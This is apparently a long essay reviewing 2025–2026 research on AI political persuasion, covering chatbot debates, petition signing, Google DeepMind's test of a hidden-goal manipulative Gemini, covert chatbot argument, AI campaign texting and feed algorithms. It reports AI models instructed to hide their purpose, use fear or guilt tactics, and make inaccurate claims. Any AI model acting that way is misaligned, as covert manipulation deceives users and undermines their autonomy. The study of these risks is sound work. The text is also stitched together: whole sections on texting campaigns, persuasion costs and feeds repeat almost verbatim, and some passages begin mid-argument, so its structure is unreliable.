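The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 debaters returned for about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain of about 1 point could easily have been due to chance. Across the experiments with laypeople and debaters, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, and the highest estimate was still 4 points below the AI's.

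The researchers then limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater's typical message had 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write.

So the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and writing faster, rather than from subtler rhetoric or a deeper grasp of psychology. That is little comfort, because a campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down. But the experiment's rules also held the humans back. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled pasting, and they stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste prepared answers might close some of the gap.

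### What a 48% conversion rate means

Among people in the study who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

Of every 100 opponents of a policy who talked to the AI, 48 ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24 to 34 of every 100 who talked to a person. A computer randomly assigned opponents to the AI or a person, so this gap of 14 to 24 people per hundred is good evidence that the AI was better at turning opponents into supporters.

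The figure of 48 is harder to interpret on its own. People don't give exactly the same rating twice, so some who start just below the middle of the scale would finish just above it even after a chat about an unrelated topic such as recycling. Those people would have to be subtracted from the 48 to isolate the chatbot's effect. The figure also counts a move from 45 to 55 as turning an opponent into a supporter, just like a move from 5 to 95, though only the second is a conversion in the ordinary sense. The debaters had picked these ten policies because they expected to argue them well, so the figure can't be applied to issues such as abortion or to party loyalty.

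The other 52 talked with the most persuasive opponent in the study and still didn't end up agreeing with it.

Most of the change didn't last, either. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants in the attitude experiments again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Somebody who talks to a campaign's chatbot three weeks before an election would probably keep a good part of the change in opinion until polling day, but little of it by the following year.

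### Why many claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that AI persuades by supplying relevant, checkable claims faster than a person can. A human debater using 54 words can make one or two points. In a single turn, a chatbot can answer the objection, cite a statistic, give an example from another country and address a concern the listener hasn't raised yet.

In the *Science* experiments, the instruction to use facts produced the most claims and the most persuasion. Across the eight strategies, those that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies to compare, it could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

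The debater experiments are stronger evidence. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

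However, nobody has varied only the number of claims. A slower AI also writes shorter messages and seems more human, and either could affect how people respond to it. Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbots to use facts, but Chen and colleagues object that the ban may simply have made the chatbots worse at conversation.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence against the theory. They copied the *Science* study's instruction to use information word for word and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. When they had another AI model rate 4,790 conversations, prominent sources and numbers had no clear link with changes of opinion. Suggestions that the person do something, such as ring a state representative, had the strongest link. The change of opinion may have prompted the suggestion,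 since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already coming round. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. The volume of information probably does matter, but telling a model to use more facts is no longer a reliable way to make it persuasive.

It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for premise 3, on whether people's choices remain their own. People respond to reasons in the first two cases, but in the third they respond to quantity,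 so a chatbot could persuade them even with a long list of bad arguments.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims that chatbots made in the *Science* experiments, and rated 81% of them as accurate. They also compared a sample of the model's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers.

But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Instructing the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In one experiment with GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56%. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

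The falsehoods don't seem to be the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," the psychologist David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, told Science News. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of accurate ones and starts adding false ones.

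If so, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy in current models is not inevitable. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 points without making models any less persuasive. In the debater experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A developer who cared about accuracy could probably keep most of the persuasiveness and avoid most of the errors, but a campaign that cares only about votes has less reason to try.

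Those participants were bad at spotting errors. The proportion of false claims they heard barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones did. This supports one part of premise 2, that people cannot notice the influence, at least during a fast conversation with nothing else to consult.

In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, as Vargiu and Nai note, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to facts. In a press release that The Good Men Project republished, Rand added that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

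### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider on a survey takes little effort. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom, AI models tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. The researchers had instructed the models to hide that purpose. To count as a signatory, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates.

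The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave about 8p more of their bonus pay to the organisation behind the petition.

The chatbots that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05), and across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment the correlation was 0.18. With so few data points, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than people, so they don't show whether somebody whose mind has changed is more likely to sign than somebody whose mind hasn't.

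Other results, though, also suggest that changing someone's mind is different from getting a supporter to act. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of every strategy raised it the most, by 23.7. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already had. A chatbot could therefore help one side in an election without converting anybody, by getting more of that side's existing supporters to vote. Studies that measure only attitudes would miss this effect.

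In the last of the debater study's experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on charity donations, comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The canvassers' figure could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the ratio is less certain than the AI's lead of about 15p. The canvassers were also typing, so they lost any advantage their voices and faces would have given them. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

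### Orders to manipulate

None of these experiments tried to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind tried to do so with its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal and orders to pursue it with tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no such orders, and that the researchers had told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

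In the conversations about policy, another AI model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them, against 8.8% from the other. Both versions changed more opinions about policy than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing preferences, but no better at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards did. The less manipulative version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences about supplements.

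A more manipulative chatbot isn't always more persuasive, and counting its tricks is a poor way to predict how many people it will sway. The count also misses some of what philosophers would call manipulation. Both versions of the chatbot concealed their goals, so if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, both were manipulating people throughout.

Results from India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the other experiments used British or American participants, so any claim about "most people" needs caution. Results were more uniform within Britain. In the debater study, researchers sorted participants into 49 overlapping groups by age, politics and other traits, and the AI's lead over humans was statistically clear in 45 of them.

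### Paid participants in assigned conversations

The participants in all of these studies had volunteered for research, mostly through websites that pay people to take part. The researchers decided who would talk to a persuasive chatbot and usually chose the topic. People in the *Science* experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for seven on average. But they had set aside time for a survey, and someone using a phone at a bus stop has other things to look at.

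Most of the results also rely on people reporting their own opinions minutes after a conversation whose purpose many must have guessed. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such politeness would hardly last ten months. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the original 12.9 was sincere. The signed petitions are better evidence because they required a real name and email address.

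The chatbot also had no opponent, whereas a real campaign is full of competing messages, as Vargiu and Nai point out. The human persuaders in the debater study were strangers to the participants, and a relative or an old friend might have been much harder for the AI to beat.

These experiments measure only what happens once a conversation has begun. Whether AI can change minds "at scale", as premise 1 says, also depends on how many voters would begin one. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best are also the ones people may be least willing to have in their own time.

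However, they cannot grow as much. If only 1% of the people a campaign contacts will talk to its chatbot, the chatbot can convert at most 1% of those contacted.

In experiments with models from 2024 and early 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos once people were exposed to them, whether the chatbot claimed to be human or admitted to being an AI. In their simulations, which added the cost of getting a voter's attention, persuading one voter cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods.

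Chen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat, because traditional persuasion is much easier to expand. A campaign with more money can buy ads that reach another million television viewers, but it can't readily buy conversations between a million people and a chatbot about tax. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. Chatbots have since become more persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments described earlier, the same team found that newer models persuaded people more than campaign videos did. The improvement should lower the cost per persuaded voter if people are as willing to reply as before.

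### Three million text messages

Campaigns could try this on real voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026, when several firms sold them AI agents that discuss politics by text message. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers, according to Public Radio East's *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The campaign supplies speeches, press releases and policy documents for the agent to draw on.

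CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

In July the firm had given Public Radio East figures that look more impressive. It said that 5% to 10% of people responded, and that 10% to 20% of those went on to exchange ten or more texts. Together, these ranges mean that 0.5% to 2% of recipients had long exchanges. So the numbers are consistent if the firm counts only the longer exchanges as conversations, and not every response, since a reply like "who is this?" gives a chatbot little to work with.

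The American part of the *Nature* study of chatbots and presidential candidates gives a rough idea of how often conversations like these change a vote. David Rand, one of its senior authors, said that about one in 25 participants switched the candidate they intended to vote for, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At that rate, 1,400 of the 35,000 people would have switched, or about one for every 2,100 texts sent.

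The true number is probably lower, for several reasons:

- Voting intentions are not votes, as Rand himself pointed out. Naming a different candidate to a researcher costs nothing.
- Only a third of the American effect remained after a month. If switching faded at the same rate, conversations held a month before polling day would yield fewer than 500 changed votes.
- The researchers recruited people on gig-work websites to talk for about six minutes. The voters who answer a campaign's text have selected themselves, and many of them presumably like the candidate already. A supporter cannot be converted.

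However, a campaign on a public platform cannot easily reach millions of voters without someone who monitors the platform noticing. A large campaign is more likely to go unnoticed on private messaging apps, because outsiders can't see what circulates there.

### Feeds that nobody built to persuade

A feed algorithm has a ready audience because people choose to open the app, often many times a day. Its influence might therefore be large even if no single post is very persuasive. Researchers can test this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and leaving other users' feeds unchanged.

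Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on the biggest experiments of this kind, around the 2020 American presidential election. In one, published by Guess and colleagues in *Science* in 2023, tens of thousands of consenting users spent three months with a feed that showed the newest posts first. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. In another, Nyhan and colleagues cut what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

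These results led many people to doubt that feed algorithms affect political opinions much.

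## Do propaganda and algorithms move people as much in ordinary life?

When people chat with an AI in their own time, they rarely have the kind of conversation that laboratory experiments arrange. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much this difference matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

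Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, over ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves someone from the middle of the group past about 14% of the others, and a shift of 0.034 moves them past about 1%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the conversation's effect was equivalent to 21 percentage points and the covert argument's to 1. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly a thousand people, and an effect of 0.034 would be hard to tell from no effect.

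The covert chatbot might have failed because the topic seldom came up, or because it came up and people weren't convinced. Kalla attributes the failure mainly to limited exposure. A chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so in his view survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. The results from the group that had the open conversation support his explanation. Its members came from the same pool, and one conversation moved them a great deal, so the participants weren't generally immune to an AI's arguments.

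But we can't tell from the averages how often the topic arose, so the overall result has more than one possible explanation. Covert arguments may have worked as well as the open conversation, with only about one participant in eleven having a single such conversation in eight weeks. Or everyone may have met the covert arguments, which were a tenth as effective as the open conversation. That is plausible too, since a remark slipped into an answer about household budgets is weaker than several minutes of sustained argument, and a shift in the second week could have faded by the eighth.

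Counting the conversations that touched on the policy would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could then compare only the people in each group who raised it. The comparison would be fair because the topic should have come up about as often with the ordinary chatbot, at least at first. If the covert chatbot had little effect even on the people who raised the policy, that would suggest that they resisted or that its arguments were weak. If it had a large effect on them, most of the others escaped its influence only because they had talked about something else.

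The distinction matters for premise 2, that people cannot notice or resist AI's influence, because someone who never encounters an argument has not shown that she can resist it.

### Reaching people and convincing them

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, divide mass persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. The effect on the public is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. Laboratory studies show the message to every participant, so they measure only the average effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, similarly object that research with enforced exposure leaves aside whether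 people regard a campaign's use of AI as legitimate. Someone who finds it offensive can delete the message, but a paid survey participant has less reason to do so.

A campaign's effect depends on its audience size multiplied by its persuasiveness, so doubling either one helps equally, but the two don't have the same room to grow. If only 1% of the people a campaign contacts will talk to its chatbot, the chatbot can persuade at most 1% of the people contacted, even if it converts everyone who talks to it.

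In experiments with models from 2024 and early 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos once people were exposed to them. Whether the chatbot claimed to be a human or said it was an AI made no detectable difference. In simulations that included the cost of getting a voter's attention, persuading one voter cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods.

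They nevertheless concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat, because traditional persuasion is much easier to expand. A campaign can pay to reach another million television viewers, but it has no similar way to get a million people to discuss tax with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. Chatbots have since become more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that newer models did better than campaign videos, which should lower the cost of persuading each voter if people remain as willing to reply.

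### Three million text messages

Campaigns could try this on real voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Several firms sold them AI agents that discuss politics by text message. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers, according to Public Radio East's *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The campaign supplies the speeches, press releases and policy documents that the agent draws on.

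CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

In July the firm had given Public Radio East more impressive-looking figures. It said that 5% to 10% of people responded, and that 10% to 20% of those went on to exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5% to 2% of recipients had long exchanges. The two sets of figures are therefore consistent if the firm counts only these longer exchanges as conversations, and not brief replies such as "who is this?"

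The American part of the *Nature* study of chatbots and presidential candidates gives a rough figure for how often a conversation changes a vote. David Rand, one of its senior authors, said that about one in 25 participants switched the candidate they intended to vote for, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). At that rate, these conversations with 35,000 people would have changed 1,400 votes, or about one for every 2,100 texts sent.

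The true number is probably lower, for several reasons:

- Voting intentions are not votes, as Rand himself pointed out. Naming a different candidate to a researcher costs nothing.
- Only a third of the American effect remained after a month. If switching faded at the same rate, conversations held a month before polling day would yield fewer than 500 changed votes.
- The researchers recruited people on gig-work websites to talk for about six minutes. The voters who answer a campaign's text have selected themselves, and many of them presumably like the candidate already, so the chatbot has nobody to convert.
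- Many of the conversations had other purposes, such as finding out what worries people in a district. Vector also models its agents on deep canvassing, which was one of the weaker strategies in the *Science* experiments.
- Other campaigns were texting too, and some of their conversions will have cancelled these out.
- The totals come from a firm that sells the service.

There are also reasons to think the effect could have been larger. In the Canadian and Polish parts of the study, one in ten participants switched, and that rate would give 3,500 voters. Midterm candidates are often much less familiar than Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, so opinions of them may be easier to change. The firm's 3 million texts may also have gone to far fewer than 3 million people. In that case, the share of people affected would be higher than 0.05%, but the estimate of 1,400 voters would stay the same.

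The calculation also leaves out what a campaign gains besides conversions. Convos, a firm that supplies the same kind of technology, scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how much they support the candidate, so the campaign knows whom to contact again. Parsi telephoned people whom the system had ranked as strongly opposed to him. Vector told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the voters who reply to its texts stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which would be a very good result for a doorstep canvasser.

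Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company whose AI platform texts with voters, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*. If he had spent it all on persuasion at the cost per voter that Chen and colleagues estimated, he would have gained between 2,300 and 3,500 votes. That would be a reasonable purchase for a campaign, but several million people vote in a Michigan Senate race, so it would be a very poor way to take control of the electorate.

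### Advertisements and foreign accounts

Campaigns and their allies spent far more on advertisements with AI-generated content than in 2024, when the figure was about $50,000. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted close to 300 such advertisements by the last weekend before the election, with over $187 million spent on them. Republicans sponsored most of them. One showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

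Both men won, and the Democrats won a landslide nationally, as many polls had predicted.

The result doesn't show that the advertisements did nothing, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. The Republicans might have lost by more without them, or the advertisements might have annoyed people and lost the party votes. To measure the effect, someone would have had to show the advertisements in some randomly chosen places and not in others. Researchers and strategists did find that many of the scenes were too absurd to believe.

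We can at least conclude that AI advertisements did not overcome the ordinary political forces of that year. Spending on them rose more than three-thousandfold in two years, and the party that did most of the spending still lost badly. The spending also shows that, although AI makes it cheap to produce a video of an opponent defacing a Bible, a campaign still has to pay for people to see it.

Foreign governments had even more trouble finding an audience. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but the efforts appeared minimal overall. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, targeted American, Israeli and French elections at once with more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts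 on X, boosted by more than 1,000 automated accounts. A campaign linked to Iran published about 100 articles under invented writers' names from July 2025, though most were about Iran's relations with the United States.

The number of posts in such an operation measures little beyond how active its operators were. Engagement figures can also rise without any voter reading the posts, because automated accounts can share and like what fake accounts write. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations are likely to fail at the first step, reaching people. They can do better if an influencer or politician, who already has an audience, repeats their material.

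The campaigns that investigators caught may not be typical of secret campaigns. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, warned that some attempts might come to light only much later, and that their targets have an incentive to keep quiet. However, a campaign on a public platform cannot easily reach millions of voters without anyone who monitors the platform noticing. A large campaign is more likely to go unnoticed on private messaging apps, because outsiders can't see what circulates there.

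### Feeds that nobody built to persuade

A feed algorithm already has an audience, because people open the app themselves, often many times a day. Its influence might therefore be large even if no single post is very persuasive. Researchers can test this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and leaving others alone.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran the biggest experiments of this kind with outside academics around the American presidential election of 2020. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues studied tens of thousands of consenting users and, for three months, gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. In another,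 Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These results gave good reason to doubt that feed algorithms affect political opinions much. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the same period, so the algorithmic feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual. The experiments also changed only individual users' feeds. If politicians and newspapers across a country write angrier things because the algorithm rewards anger, switching one user to a chronological feed doesn't change what they write.

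Later experiments on X found effects. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 volunteers install a browser extension, which meant they did not need the platform's permission. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers likened this to roughly three years of change among Americans generally.

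Two points is a small shift, but the experiment only reordered existing posts, so it isolates the algorithm's part of the influence. Ten days is too short to learn whether the shift would have grown, levelled off or disappeared. Changes in feelings towards a party also don't necessarily change votes, since most people who dislike the other party slightly less will still vote for their own.

In 2026, Gauthier and colleagues published a longer experiment in *Nature*. They had assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions, for instance on which issues mattered most, on the criminal investigations of Trump and on the war in Ukraine. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other side did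 not change.

Users who switched the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, showed no comparable change. The algorithm had promoted conservative activists, and users had begun following them. They still followed those accounts after the switch, so they kept seeing the posts.

This may explain much of the disagreement with the 2020 studies. Those experiments turned off the algorithmic feed for people who were used to it, and doing the same on X also had little effect. The algorithm could have changed people's opinions before the experiment began, in which case turning it off would show no effect. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners and rules. But the older results are weaker evidence that feeds are harmless than they seemed in 2023.

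The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X wanted to favour conservatives. An algorithm that maximises attention could promote one party's activists just because they are better at holding attention, and users would see the same posts as if X had favoured that party on purpose.

### Chatbots that voters consult by choice

Some voters now consult a chatbot unprompted, which removes the obstacle that defeats most campaign messages. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* describes a Californian whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Anthropic's Claude and asked who fitted his values. Claude helped him narrow the governor's race to two Democrats, and he finished the ballot in half an hour. Many more people read about the election in AI search summaries, at least 38% of voters according to a trade body for political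 consultants cited by Hindustan Times.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) offers some evidence of what chatbots can do with people who arrive on their own initiative. It reports a randomised trial of an AI sales agent, Javo, on 85 commercial websites. The agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no agent. It was no worse than human sales staff, within the trial's margin, and each conversation cost 1.8% as much. But many visitors to a shop already want to buy something, so helping them choose a pair of boots is easier than changing their minds about a political party.

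Campaigns have noticed that voters use chatbots to learn about candidates. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots gave confused answers about his race. He got himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, an online reference work about elections, so that chatbots would have information to draw on. That served the public, but others have used deception. The cybersecurity firm VisionHeight found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites that posed as local newspapers and were designed to get chatbots to produce favourable coverage of congressional candidates. A voter who asks a chatbot about her congressman may then read propaganda that its author did not have to send her directly.

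A chatbot's answers can also be slanted when nobody is trying to persuade. In a study published in 2026, the Yale sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues had people read short accounts of historical events, such as the Seattle general strike of 1919, written either by Wikipedia or by a language model. People who read summaries that the researchers had not asked the model to slant expressed somewhat more liberal opinions afterwards than people who read Wikipedia. The slant presumably came from the model's training, and a reader who wanted a quick summary would have had little reason to look for it.

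While Karell's participants read what researchers gave them, a Princeton team examined what ChatGPT tells people in their own accounts (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, 2026). The team recruited users in five states with close Senate races, 160 before the midterms and 167 about a week afterwards. A browser extension put the same political questions to each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the answers for partisan slant.

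Before the election, ChatGPT's answers leaned somewhat towards each user's own ideology, but it almost never recommended a candidate. When users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for, it pointed to one candidate as the better match in 2 of 576 answers. When they asked after the election whom they *should have* voted for, it did so in 34 of 616, and most of those answers favoured Democrats. The lean towards the user's own party was smaller after the election and could have been chance. These preliminary results measure the slant of the answers, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

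Before polling day, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. A week after the election, none did. ChatGPT's restraint before the vote seems to have depended a good deal on choices OpenAI made for the election, and a company can reverse such choices.

### How much a small effect matters

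Sceptics argue that AI's persuasive power has mostly not been seen outside the laboratory. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has superhuman persuasion, its results should be visible by now, but he finds no evidence of them. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

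In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon compared the alarm with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that many people believed had used personal data to sway the American election and the Brexit referendum in 2016. Later research largely debunked the claims about such targeting. Simon also pointed out that people are generally sceptical of political messages, whoever writes them.

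The sceptics are probably right about the size of the effects so far. But Tadepalli's reasoning can rule out only large effects. If texting agents changed 1,400 votes across dozens of districts, nobody could detect the change in the election returns. Kalla's experiment, which appeared eight days after Tadepalli's post, is better evidence because it had a comparison group and could detect a change that no observer would notice.

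Eight weeks of covert argument did not add up to much, which counts against the reply that small effects accumulate. Two-thirds of the effect in the American part of the *Nature* study was also gone after a month, according to Free Malaysia Today. But the study of X's feed describes how influence can last. The algorithm changed whom people followed, which continued to change what they read.

Small effects can also add up across people. Kalla's figure of 1 percentage point already accounts for users who never mentioned the policy, so it doesn't need to be reduced further for limited reach. If a popular chatbot had 100 million users and half of them initially opposed a policy, a shift of 1 point among those opponents would be 500,000 people. The true effect may be zero, and an audit like Princeton's might expose the scheme. Still, the chatbot's owner is in a much stronger position to influence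 people than a campaign that texts strangers.

Far fewer people than that can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The 1,400 voters in the texting example would have been more than enough if they had all lived there, though a firm can't know in advance which state will be that close.

Influence might also go undetected. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses comments from AI accounts that debated users on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Outside researchers had deployed the accounts without disclosing that they were AI, and stopped after an ethical backlash. Secret persuasion of this kind is clearly possible, but people who join a debating forum have chosen to be argued with, and secrecy did not make Kalla's chatbot effective among people who had not made that choice.

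AI could also damage trust without changing votes. Simon fears a steady loss of confidence in institutions. Ahmed told CNA that convincing fakes let people dismiss genuine evidence as invented, and that election results cannot show this harm. He is right about election results, but Americans' trust in their institutions was falling for decades before chatbots existed, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to compare people who had encountered many fakes with similar people who had not.

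Finally, reaching people may not remain difficult. A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that a future AI system could influence a person, her friends and allies, and her social media, so that she might be unable to avoid its influence even if she tried. The evidence from 2026 shows nothing close to this. But if AI systems came to write or select most of what people read, the low reply rates that limited the texting campaigns would no longer protect anyone, and voters would have to rely on their own ability to resist.

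## Can people resist AI manipulation and recover from it?

Premise 2 of the argument for AI guidance is that people cannot notice AI's influence, resist it or recover from it. In studies done by September 2026, people were bad at noticing manipulation unaided, resisted it better after a few sentences of warning, and recovered from false beliefs when someone corrected them straight away.

### Labels and instructions

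Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Such labels seem to do little to protect people from persuasion.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points.

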